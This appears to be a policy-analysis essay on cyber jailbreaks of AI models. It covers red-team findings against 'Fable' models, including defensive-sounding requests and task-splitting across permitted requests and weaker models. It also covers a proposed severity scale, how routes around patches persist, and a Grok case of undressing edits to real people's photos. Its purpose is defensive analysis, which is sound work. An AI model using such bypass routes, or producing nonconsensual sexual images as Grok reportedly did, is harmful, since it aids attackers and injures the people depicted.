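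A September test shows how far the boundary moved. Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 in 24 scenarios, each with a single code file containing a known vulnerability. According to Anthropic, the attacker got the model to identify the vulnerabilities and, in some scenarios, to write inputs that demonstrate them, but it got no working exploits. Anthropic noted that its policy now permits both identifying vulnerabilities and writing such inputs. These results closely resemble Anthropic's description of what Amazon found in June.

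This is good evidence that Anthropic considered the behaviour minor. It is weaker evidence that the behaviour was harmless in June, because Anthropic set both the old rule and the new one, and because other models improved over the summer. Flaws that only a strong model could find in June may have been easier to find with other models by September.

When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic also expected people to find limited ways past the model's safeguards. SC Media reported that the UK government's AI Security Institute tested the launch version and within a few hours developed a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two days, the institute had extended the approach to multi-step malicious tasks. From that description, its result sounds more serious than Amazon's, although Anthropic said on 12 June that the potential jailbreaks disclosed to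 it had all been benign or minor.

### Moussouris's argument and the replies

Moussouris argued that Amazon's prompts worked because they were defensive requests. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, and it has to write a test to confirm the repair. Any safeguard that reliably prevents those steps will therefore make the model worse at fixing software. She concluded that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying to fix it would only make the model less useful for defence.

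One reply is that an attacker could use the same process to spot weaknesses, because the model must find a vulnerability before it can repair it (Kahn, 2026, *‘Fix this code’*). This is true, but it adds little danger when the flaw is already public, as some of those in Amazon's tests were. It would matter much more for an unknown flaw in widely used software. Moussouris's argument is strongest for the examples in the report and weaker for the difficult flaws that Anthropic most wanted to keep from attackers.

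Anthropic's patch blocked a technique that she had said could not meaningfully be fixed, which seems to be another point against her, but it left in place the capability that her main claim was about. She was also right that blocking the technique would hurt ordinary programming, as Anthropic admitted. Without a false positive rate, it is impossible to tell whether the loss was large enough to justify her warning.

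Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5, so the damage from the patch wasn't permanent. Moussouris hadn't accounted for a provider patching quickly and repairing much of the damage later. However, Anthropic reduced false positives partly by permitting vulnerability searches, the kind of work she had defended.

The September tests also partly support her critics. Contractors at Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1's safeguards. One involved only finding and repairing a vulnerability. In four others, the contractors obtained a working exploit, partly from harmless-looking material that Fable 5.1 had supplied under its normal rules. A less capable model had to supply the crucial steps that turned this material into an attack, and Anthropic expects that such models could produce comparable results unaided. Defensive help can therefore contribute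 to an attack, but Fable 5.1's help may not have made much difference in these cases.

Anthropic had brought Moussouris in and she campaigned against the controls, so she was not a fully independent judge. As far as she knew, she was also the only outside expert who had read the report. Kahn reports that, according to an unnamed source, the administration viewed her as a "radical Democrat", but this has no bearing on her account of what the researchers did.

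### The open letter

On 14 June, Stamos and other security leaders published the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, which asked the government to lift the controls. More than 40 people had signed it by that evening and nearly 150 within days, including security executives from Adobe, Zoom and Sophos. The signatories argued that any model meant to write secure code must be able to check whether code is secure. They also said that people could get the same results from GPT-5.5, Opus, Sonnet and Kimi.

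Anthropic's tests later supported the claim about other models. But Moussouris acknowledged that her co-signers hadn't yet read Amazon's report, so the 150 signatures are evidence of what the profession thought about the controls, not 150 separate checks of the finding.

The letter's broader claim, that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and turning them into exploits, was weaker. Stamos himself told Axios that only the Mythos models could turn proofs of concept into fully autonomous attacks, and Anthropic's tests had shown a wide gap in exploit writing. SC Media reported that Zack Korman, co-founder of the security start-up Embroidery, thought the letter's statements contradicted each other. The blogger Davi Ottenheimer also opposed the controls, but criticised some signatories for playing down abilities they had previously described as a threat.

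The signatories also asked that any future regulation rest on scientific evaluations and give companies appropriate time to fix problems. A 90-minute deadline is clearly too short. It might be enough to tighten a classifier's threshold, but not to train and check a new classifier.

### The government's case

The government's concern was the strength of the underlying model. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models weren't national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. On this view, it didn't matter much that Haiku could reproduce Amazon's examples. If a simple request could get past some of Fable 5's safeguards, a better one might give users access to abilities that Haiku lacks.

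That is a reasonable worry about a model that millions of people can use, and officials had to act before anyone had tested it thoroughly. But the worry is about what someone might find next. Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and no public account of Amazon's report describes access to the most dangerous abilities. A ban based on the possibility of a worse jailbreak would also apply to any equally capable model, since no company claims that its safeguards are impossible to bypass.

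Four House members asked the Commerce Department for the missing evidence in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They asked whether the capability was unique to one model and whether the department had judged all models by the same standard. They understood the order to be an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs an export licence. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress had not designed the powers behind it for AI systems that the public uses over the internet.

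Later events are hard to reconcile with the strictest version of the government's position. In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, a more capable model that openly searches source code for vulnerabilities. If Fable 5's ability to do this had been a serious threat in itself, Fable 5.1 should have been a greater one. The events fit better with a narrower complaint. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the report as an isolated finding when it should have moved to fix the problem or pause access. Anthropic had a fix ready within 18 days, so it was able to do what the government asked, even if it could not have met the deadline.

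### Why Anthropic patched it anyway

The patch prevented little direct harm under Anthropic's high-uplift rule, because weaker public models could produce the same output. The decision rule for thresholds would also favour allowing such requests, unless the classifier stops harder and more dangerous ones too.

Fable 5 was offline, so Anthropic had to choose between restoring it with the new classifier and leaving it unavailable. Even if the classifier had wrongly interrupted one debugging session in 20, most programmers would have been better off with the patched model than with no access. Accepting the patch to restore the service was therefore sensible, whether or not it reduced misuse.

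The patch was only part of the settlement. Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, faster notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also began drafting a shared jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic didn't say which of these measures persuaded the Commerce Department to lift the controls, though Tom's Hardware credited a single filter with ending the standoff.

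## Grading how serious a jailbreak is

Every targeted patch causes some false positives, so a provider needs to know how serious a jailbreak is before deciding whether to block it. If a provider patches 30 reported techniques, and each patch wrongly flags a different 0.1% of harmless coding sessions, the patches together interrupt 3% of those sessions. If most of the techniques gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, programmers are interrupted for very little protection.

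Providers can't expect to patch every jailbreak. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't establish how hard the remaining jailbreaks are to find, so better classifiers are still worth building. Some jailbreak reports will always be more urgent than others, and Anthropic has invited more reports by opening a programme for researchers to submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5.

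Governments also need a way to judge severity. When Amazon's finding reached Washington in June, officials and Anthropic had no common scale for comparing their views. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, said the researchers could apparently extract information useful for cyberattacks, while Anthropic described the same work as routine defence.

In July, Anthropic published an early draft of Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), the shared scale it was developing with other companies. The grades run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high severity to CJS-4 (critical). Each grade is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. If each step multiplied severity by four, a critical jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a low one.

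### The four axes

A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes. The first two describe what an attacker gains, and the other two how soon the jailbreak could cause real harm.

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Public tools or weaker models can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
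| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work on? | One vulnerability | Many different targets and tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to turn the known technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, or one or two tries |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public, or easy enough to find that it might as well be |

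Capability gain, also called uplift, has a top score of 4. Unreliable output lowers the score. For example, if a jailbroken model lists 100 possible flaws and only three are real, the attacker still needs an expert to identify those three.

Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different kinds of skill. A jailbreak might take weeks of careful prompting but produce an exploit that would have taken a professional hacker months. It would score high on capability gain and low on ease. A one-line prompt that gets a basic explanation of phishing would have the opposite scores.

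A jailbreak's discoverability score can change overnight even if the model doesn't. A technique scores 0 while a researcher keeps it confidential and gets the full score once someone posts it online, so a provider has to regrade old findings when they leak. The provider also shouldn't rely too heavily on one researcher's silence, because someone else may find the same technique independently.

### How the scores combine

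The four scores add up to a total that determines the initial grade. Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit", which suggests a reason for adding them. If each score is roughly the logarithm of a quantity, adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the quantities:

log(gain × breadth × ease × discoverability) = log(gain) + log(breadth) + log(ease) + log(discoverability)

On this reading, a jailbreak that is twice as broad and twice as easy to use is about four times as serious.

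Adding the scores gives the wrong result when an attacker gains nothing, because the other axes still contribute points. Multiplying the scores would make the total zero. For example, a famous prompt that made a model repeat a textbook's account of ransomware could score high on ease and discoverability. Anthropic therefore stops scoring when capability gain is 0 and grades the finding CJS-0.

For everything else, the initial grade is a minimum. Reviewers can raise it if they think the total understates the real risk, and Anthropic gives three examples of when they might:

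- The jailbreak has produced something severe enough to need a response by itself, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.
- The provider has no fix available in the near term.
- The jailbreak becomes materially more dangerous in combination with other unresolved findings.

The first of these corrects for a weakness in the breadth score. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0 for breadth, but in cybersecurity one vulnerability can be enough to do serious damage.

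Reviewers can't lower a grade below its initial level, even if the total overstates the risk. This rule is cautious in the same way as a safety margin and has a similar drawback, because an inflated grade may lead to an unnecessary patch that blocks more requests from legitimate users.

### Log4Shell

Anthropic's appendix to the draft applies the scale to a hypothetical model jailbroken into finding the Log4Shell flaw. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today the same behavior would have a capability gain of 0, and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0.

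A grade can therefore go out of date. A patch that was worth its false positives in June may no longer be worth them in December, once public tools can do what the jailbreak allowed. Regrading old jailbreaks could help legitimate users, because the provider could remove some patches as well as add new ones.

The example also shows how a reviewer could grade a jailbreak too leniently. A technique that finds Log4Shell today might also find unknown flaws. If the reviewer tested it only on Log4Shell, it would get a 0, which is accurate for that old flaw but could understate the risk from the technique.

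### Scoring Amazon's finding

Amazon's finding raises the same difficulty. The scores in this table are the author's own calculation from the published facts, not an official grade.

| Axis | Published facts | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker public models found the same flaws and wrote the same demonstration of an exploit | 0 |
| Breadth | The technique worked on several vulnerabilities | Above 0 |
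| Ease of weaponization | The request was simple, but by Moussouris's account people had to turn the output into test scripts by hand | Uncertain |
| Discoverability | Anthropic has publicly described the approach as asking the model to fix the flaws in some code | Full score, or close to it |

The result is CJS-0 because a capability gain of 0 ends the scoring, regardless of the other three rows. This is consistent with Anthropic's view that the jailbreak was minor.

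The result also depends heavily on the capability gain score. If that score were 1, the other scores would count too, and at least two of them would add to the total. A gain of 1 is plausible, because the draft counts speeding up an expert as a gain, and the weaker models may have been slower or needed more attempts. The technique might also achieve more on harder code. The estimate is a reasonable grade for what Amazon demonstrated, but it may be too low for the technique in general.

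On this estimate, the finding didn't deserve a patch on its own merits, although Anthropic had other reasons to make one.

### Comparison with CVSS

Anthropic modelled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, a US non-profit, owns CVSS, which is now in version 4.0, according to Intigriti's *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security*. Intigriti, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, argues that CVSS still suits many AI security findings but that AI safety needs something more tailored to the customer.

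The main difference between the two scales is that a CVSS base score rates the flaw itself, while the CJS scale compares a jailbreak with whatever else an attacker could use. Log4Shell received the maximum CVSS score of 10, and that score doesn't fall when scanners are updated to detect it. A jailbreak's CJS grade depends on products the provider doesn't control.

They also inform different decisions. When a software company releases a fix, each customer has to install it, and thousands of organisations use CVSS to decide which fixes to install first. An AI provider can patch its hosted model for everyone at once, so the order of installation matters less to it than whether the patch will block too much legitimate work.

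The CJS scale isn't enough to decide how quickly to patch a jailbreak, because none of its axes measures how much the patch would disrupt honest users. Suppose two jailbreaks have the same grade. One relies on a strange encoding that honest users almost never type, so blocking it would inconvenience hardly anyone. The other relies on asking the model to fix some code, and blocking that could repeatedly interrupt programmers. The provider should probably patch the first immediately and spend longer on the second, so it needs an estimate of false positives alongside the grade.

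Experience with CVSS suggests other gaps. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. One reason is that a severity score doesn't record whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. Security teams now also use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that a flaw will be exploited in the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber says this system can achieve the same reduction in risk with an eighth of the repair work. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced its CVSS-based repair rules with a decision framework that accounts for more of the circumstances.

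Anthropic's scale includes ease of weaponization and discoverability, which both affect how soon attackers might use a jailbreak, but neither measures whether they are already using it. A provider could check its own logs for this, which software companies often can't do because their products run on other people's machines.

Resilient Cyber also wants a severity grade to reflect where the model is running, because a jailbroken customer service chatbot is much less dangerous than a jailbroken agent with access to a company's live systems. This matters a lot for prompt injection, where the attacker uses the victim's access. It matters less for the misuse that Anthropic's classifiers target, because someone who wants Fable 5 to write an exploit can use their own account and connect their own tools.

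### Providers grading their own failures

A provider has an interest in giving jailbreaks of its own models low grades. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors scoring their own vulnerabilities, which it says some do. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. His article *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* draws on experience of reporting jailbreaks. It says that labs listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute the severity, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act.

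The rule against lowering a grade gives limited protection, because the provider can still choose low scores at the start. It would be more useful for the provider, the person who reported the jailbreak and an outside body to each score it separately and publish all four scores. Publishing the scores needn't reveal the technique, and it would let readers see whether the three disagreed about the danger or only about how easy the technique was to find.

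Capability gain deserves the closest scrutiny because a score of 0 there settles the grade, and reviewers can disagree about what counts as "existing tools". Anthropic's draft defines these to include scanners, public exploit frameworks and similar public resources. A rival's hosted model might be able to do the same work but usually refuse. If reviewers count everything that model can do, they assume the attacker can also get past its safeguards, but if they leave it out, they may treat a common ability as unique. A model that anyone can download is a much more reliable baseline, because its developer can't add a classifier to copies people already have.

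Grading jailbreaks one at a time can also hide the danger of using several minor ones together. For example, one jailbreak might get a model to find a flaw, another to write an exploit, and a third to hide the attack from antivirus software. Each could score low for breadth, yet together they cover most of an attack. Anthropic lets reviewers raise a grade for this reason, but they have to notice the connection. They could easily miss it if the company files low-graded reports away, or if one of the jailbreaks works on a competitor's model and only the competitor knows about it.

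### Rival schemes

Anthropic's proposal already has competitors. OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common software risks, is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which had reached version 0.8 when Resilient Cyber described it. The system covers many kinds of AI vulnerabilities, including poisoned training data and misaligned agents. Resilient Cyber considers OWASP the natural organization to host a jailbreak scale, partly because the project's founding members include government bodies and banks as well as AI companies. The article's author is also a founding member, so the recommendation isn't neutral.

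0din's *Jailbreak Evaluation* proposes another CVSS-like score, which begins with how many models a jailbreak affects. Anthropic's CJS scale has no axis for this. 0din's score would reflect the alarm of a security team that uses several major models and learns that a technique works on all of them. On the CJS scale, working on many models could lower a jailbreak's grade, because an attacker who can get the same result elsewhere gains less from any one model.

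In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, proposed its own CVSS-style rating. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the rating considers capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes. A shared industry scale would help avoid what Resilient Cyber calls the worst outcome, in which every lab and regulator has a different scale. But the grading still wouldn't be independent, since some of the forum's members make the models that would be rated.

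### Response times

A grade is most useful if it commits the provider to act by a certain time. In June, Anthropic promised that once it had confirmed a jailbreak was in the most severe class, it would immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations. Its example of that class was a jailbreak that attackers were already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. Anthropic was also setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

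That is a narrow commitment. It sets no deadline for finishing the mitigations, and it doesn't cover a merely high-severity jailbreak. It also takes effect only after Anthropic has confirmed the grade, and the company set no deadline for confirming it.

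## Testing which other routes to the capability remain

Even a patch that arrives immediately blocks only the technique it was built for. An attacker wants a result, such as a working exploit, and usually has several routes to it. The patch's value depends on how much worse the best remaining route is than the blocked one. A provider that announces a 99% block rate has measured only one route, so anyone judging the fix also needs to test the others.

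### How much closing one route helps

Suppose an attacker can try three routes, which succeed 90%, 60% and 40% of the time, and success by one route is independent of success by the others. The attacker fails only if all three routes fail, so the overall chance of success is

1 − (0.1 × 0.4 × 0.6) = 97.6%

A patch then cuts the first route's success rate from 90% to 1%, and the overall chance becomes

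1 − (0.99 × 0.4 × 0.6) = 76.2%

The attacker still succeeds about three times in four. If the other two routes had worked only 2% and 1% of the time, the same patch would have cut the overall success rate from 90.3% to about 4%.

In general,

drop in overall success = drop in the patched route's success × chance that every other route fails

This gives 0.89 × 0.24, or 21 percentage points, in the first case and 0.89 × 0.97, or 86 points, in the second. The provider could truthfully report the same block rate in both cases.

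Real routes aren't independent. If some tasks are easy by every route and others hard by every route, the weaker routes may succeed only on tasks the best one could also do. Blocking the best route then reduces overall success from 90% to 60%, a bigger drop than if the routes were independent. If the 60% and 40% routes instead succeed on entirely different tasks, they cover every task between them, and the patch achieves nothing. A tester should therefore try the same tasks by every route and record which tasks each one completes, because separate averages don't show the overlap.

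### Other requests to the same model

The closest alternative is a different request to the same model. A targeted patch leaves the model's ability in place, so whether this works depends on how well the remaining safeguards work.

The September tests of Fable 5.1 found few successes. Anthropic reports that the contractor 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 manual and automated prompts without getting anything it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker tried to extract answers to 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and got useful information on only two, both dual-use. Zero successes on 100 harmful questions is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3%.

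These results are good, but they come from particular testers working for a limited time. In June, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) needed only a few hours to develop a jailbreak for single questions on Fable 5's launch version. A provider should repeat this kind of test after every patch, with testers who know about the patch and can adapt to it.

### The provider's other products

A company may guard the same model differently in different products. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on plainly harmful requests in 16 policy areas, with its extra production safeguards turned off. The responses were harmless 99.53% of the time on Claude.ai, where the company adds standing instructions about safety, and 94.67% of the time through the developer interface without those instructions.

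Undesirable responses were therefore about 11 times as common through the developer interface. Anthropic grades this test strictly, and many of the responses it marked as harmful discouraged the act they described. But a fix that only added instructions to Claude.ai would not affect responses to developers' requests.

Users may also be able to reach a blocked capability through the provider's other models. Fable 5.1 blocks searches for vulnerabilities in binaries, but Sonnet 5's safeguards missed some of these searches in Anthropic's test. The fallback model, Opus 4.8, is another route. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no uplift over Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because the classifiers fired consistently throughout its capability tests.

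### Grok's undressing edits

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is an example from outside cybersecurity of what can happen when a company fixes one product and leaves the others. Grok replies publicly to users of the social network X and answers privately in an app and on a website. In late December 2025, people began asking its X account to undress women and children in photographs. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported estimates that Grok had publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women.

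The company first responded by limiting image generation on X to paying subscribers. According to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026), the standalone app still generated images for people who hadn't subscribed.

On 14 January, X announced a stricter limit that stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, such as bikinis, for all users, including subscribers (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). X also blocked Grok on X from generating such images in places where they are illegal.

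The announcement didn't mention the separate Grok website, according to Matthews (2026). Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the non-profit AI Forensics, said he could still upload a photograph there and have Grok put the person in a bikini. According to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*, a reporter at The Verge found that Grok would undress him in the app, on the website and in the chatbot interface on X.

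Reuters ran a larger test, reported in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Nine reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another, all clothed, and asked for sexualized or humiliating versions. They often said that the person pictured had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. With so few requests, the drop could be due to chance.

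X's limits had some effect. Reuters found that Grok's public account no longer produced the same flood of images. Public posting had caused much of the harm by exposing victims to strangers and encouraging imitation. But someone could still make an image to pass around an office. Social Media Today reported that, months later, WIRED found dozens of public links on Grok's website that led to sexualized images and videos, some made without the subject's consent.

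The reporters also tried the same or nearly the same requests on ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, and all three declined. The easiest remaining routes were therefore in xAI's own products, where the company could have closed them. Reuters tested only mainstream chatbots, so its results don't cover image tools that people run on their own computers. Even so, applying the January limit to every version of Grok would probably have prevented much more misuse than applying it to one account.

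### Other companies' and open-weight models

In cybersecurity, some of the other routes are beyond any provider's control. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. If such a model can already do what a patch blocks, the patch mostly affects people who don't know about the model or can't run it.

Several groups have estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testers, both examined GLM-5.2. AISI published its result in July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Lee and Barry (2026) made a later estimate for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Raschka (2026) compared the general ability of open and closed models in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*.

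| Source | Open-weight model | What the estimate covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| Lee and Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days |

The CAISI figure is calculated from release dates. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June, similar in cyber ability to Opus 4.6, released in February. It found that GLM-5.2's overall ability matched that of a closed model from December 2025, so on its tests GLM-5.2 was further behind in general than in hacking. Epoch AI's figures suggest that open-weight models are further behind in hacking, since its estimate of the general lag in May was four months. The two groups used different tests and models, and it isn't clear whether open-weight models are especially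 weak at hacking.

All the cybersecurity estimates of the lag are short enough to limit how long a patch to a closed model is useful. If a closed model gained a new ability in June, a lag of six to seven months would put that ability in a downloadable model by about December or January. This is a rough guide, because the lag is an average across many tasks and a particular skill may spread faster or more slowly. AISI also found that the lag was 6–10 months through most of 2025 and has since narrowed.

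A classifier on Fable 5 can't prevent people from producing exploits with open-weight models. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found that one such model, GLM-5.3, could produce working exploits for six releases of Firefox, at about $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users.

The developers' own safeguards add little protection. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI. CAISI also found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

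Attackers are using such models. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in November that it had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed the attacks' low cost largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

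The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses under attack were new, and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. This suggests that any single patch to a frontier model would do little. The attackers didn't need the newest model's special abilities, so blocking them would have stopped few of these attacks.

### Work divided among requests or models

An attacker can also divide a task into parts that each look harmless. A classifier that evaluates one exchange at a time may then block none of them.

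In Trajectory Labs' tests of Fable 5.1, contractors spent about 74 hours and made more than 6,500 requests on tasks that each involved reproducing an exploit for a publicly documented flaw. They never got a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, and the safeguards blocked requests that stated the real objective. In 10 of the 11 breaks they reported, they had split the work into requests that Anthropic's policy allows.

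Six of those 10 sessions produced no working exploit, and the other four needed a weaker model's help. Every success was specific to its task and took a lot of manual work, so none gave the testers a method they could reuse widely.

Anthropic's view that weaker models could do as well without Fable 5.1's help is plausible for well-known flaws, but it is a prediction. A direct test would give one group of testers only the weaker model and another group both the weaker model and Fable 5.1, with the same tasks and hours. If the second group completed more tasks, the difference would measure Fable 5.1's contribution.

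Targeted patches work poorly against this route because the provider has chosen to allow each part of the work. A provider can do better by looking for patterns across conversations, but if half the work happens on another company's model, neither company sees the whole attack.

This may become a bigger problem. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that the riskiest users currently stand out by the techniques they ask for. It expects this signal to weaken as attackers build more software around models to link the stages of an attack. Individual requests would then reveal less about what the attacker was doing.

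### Resold and stolen access

A request sent through a reseller still reaches the provider's servers, where the new classifier checks it, so buying access this way does not by itself get round the classifier. It does offer a way round account bans, regional restrictions and identity checks.

Verified accounts are the exception, because the provider has relaxed its safeguards for them. Someone assessing a patch should therefore ask how many accounts it doesn't cover and how well their owners protect them. Resold access also weakens the monitoring that supports a classifier, since someone whose account the provider closes may return through another.

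### Distillation

A competitor can also copy some of a model's ability by training on its answers. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The claim is unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

A misuse classifier can keep exploits out of the answers a competitor collects. It does much less to stop the competitor from copying general programming skill, which also helps with writing exploits. This is partly why Fable 5 has a separate classifier for distillation.

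Distillation takes far more money and expertise than a jailbreak, so few attackers could do it themselves. But if one company distills the capability into a new model and publishes the weights, everyone else gets the capability without doing any distillation themselves.

### When a patch is still worth making

The arithmetic above assumes that attackers try every route, but many people give up. Suppose 1,000 people attempt misuse, of whom 600 try only the first route and 400 try all three. With the success rates of 90%, 60% and 40%, about 930 of them succeed before the patch and 311 afterwards. Misuse falls by two-thirds, mostly because the 600 don't try another route. A patch can therefore reduce casual misuse even if it barely affects determined attackers.

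Patches also add up. The next table shows what happens if a provider cuts the three routes to 1% in turn.

| Routes cut to 1% | Overall success | Reduction from the latest patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | – |
| 90% route | 76.2% | 21 points |
| 90% and 60% routes | 41.2% | 35 points |
| All three | 3.0% | 38 points |

Each patch achieves more than the one before it because the attacker has fewer alternatives left, so judging the first patch in isolation would undervalue it. However, this pattern holds only if somebody can close every route. If the 40% route is an open-weight model, patching hosted models cannot bring the attacker's overall success rate below 40%.

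A patch can also help by making attacks slower. If it blocks the best route, which takes one hour per attempt, and the next-best takes 20, an attacker with 100 hours can make five attempts instead of 100. This gains the provider time even if the second route is just as likely to work on each attempt.

Blocking is most valuable when no other available model has the ability. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote working Firefox exploits in 98.0% of trials, compared with 52.4% for Opus 5. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "still significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. For a task that only the strongest model can do, the attacker's alternatives look more like the 2% and 1% routes. A good block on such a task could keep the ability from most attackers for several months, while vetted defenders use it to find and fix flaws.

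When the alternatives are good, a patch may lead people blocked on a hosted model to switch to a downloaded one, where no company can see what they are doing. The provider then loses the chance to notice an attack that the patch has barely hindered. This effect is hard to measure, but it is a reason not to patch every low-severity jailbreak.

### Measures aimed at the capability itself

A developer can avoid chasing techniques by restricting who gets the capability or by trying to keep it out of the model.

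| Measure | What it changes | Main weakness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted release | Who can use the model | Other models catch up | Many legitimate users have to do without |
| Filtered training data | What the model learns | Someone with the weights can train it further | Defenders lose the ability too |
| Unlearning | What a trained model can still do | The ability may come back with more training | Related skills may get worse |

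Restricted release closes many routes at once, because people outside the programme can't send requests to the model. Anthropic limits direct access to its Mythos models this way. But the public Fable models share their weights with Mythos, so the restriction is only as strong as Fable's classifiers. Withholding the underlying model altogether would be more restrictive, but it would also keep the model's harmless abilities from everyone.

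ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* argues that the current approach limits the most cyber-capable American models to a few hundred listed organisations, though no one can anticipate who will be attacked next. It adds that the restrictions have moved the frontier of open-weight development to China without reducing attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, similarly argues that it is no longer possible to restrict powerful hacking abilities to benign users.

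That goes too far if the testers' estimates are right, because a lag of four to seven months makes restrictions pointless only for old abilities. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on what defenders do with it. If only a few hundred organisations can use the restricted model, a small hospital benefits mainly when one of them fixes software that the hospital also runs.

Filtering training data is one of the few measures that can survive the release of a model's weights. In October, the Chinese company Moonshot cut hacking data before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot said this reduced the model's offensive cyber abilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

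A developer's statement that it removed data doesn't show what the model can still do. Moonshot also says the model rivals the best American ones at coding, and much of exploit writing is coding. An agent can look up other information as it works. The best test would compare the model with an otherwise identical one trained on the unfiltered data, then repeat the comparison after giving both some extra training in hacking.

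Filtering can also hinder defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in because hosted models had refused to help, and a model that had learned little about attacks might have understood the log less well. Z.ai took the opposite approach to Moonshot, presenting GLM-5.3 as an "open shield" and offering to have a GLM model scan open-source projects for bugs.

Unlearning is meant to remove an ability from a model that already has it. The developer typically trains the model further so that it performs badly on a chosen subject and normally on everything else. This takes much less compute than training a new model on filtered data. But the training may suppress the ability without erasing it, and someone with the weights may then be able to restore it with a modest amount of further training. A test of unlearning should therefore include attempts to restore the ability.

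Filtering and unlearning have the same dual-use problem as classifiers. A model that can't recognise an exploitable flaw will also be worse at repairing one. Filtering may work better for narrow subjects that most users never need, such as the handling of a particular pathogen. A classifier is less thorough, but the provider can turn it off for a vetted security team and leave it on for everyone else, whereas it can't give that team an ability the model lacks.

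### A checklist for judging a claimed fix

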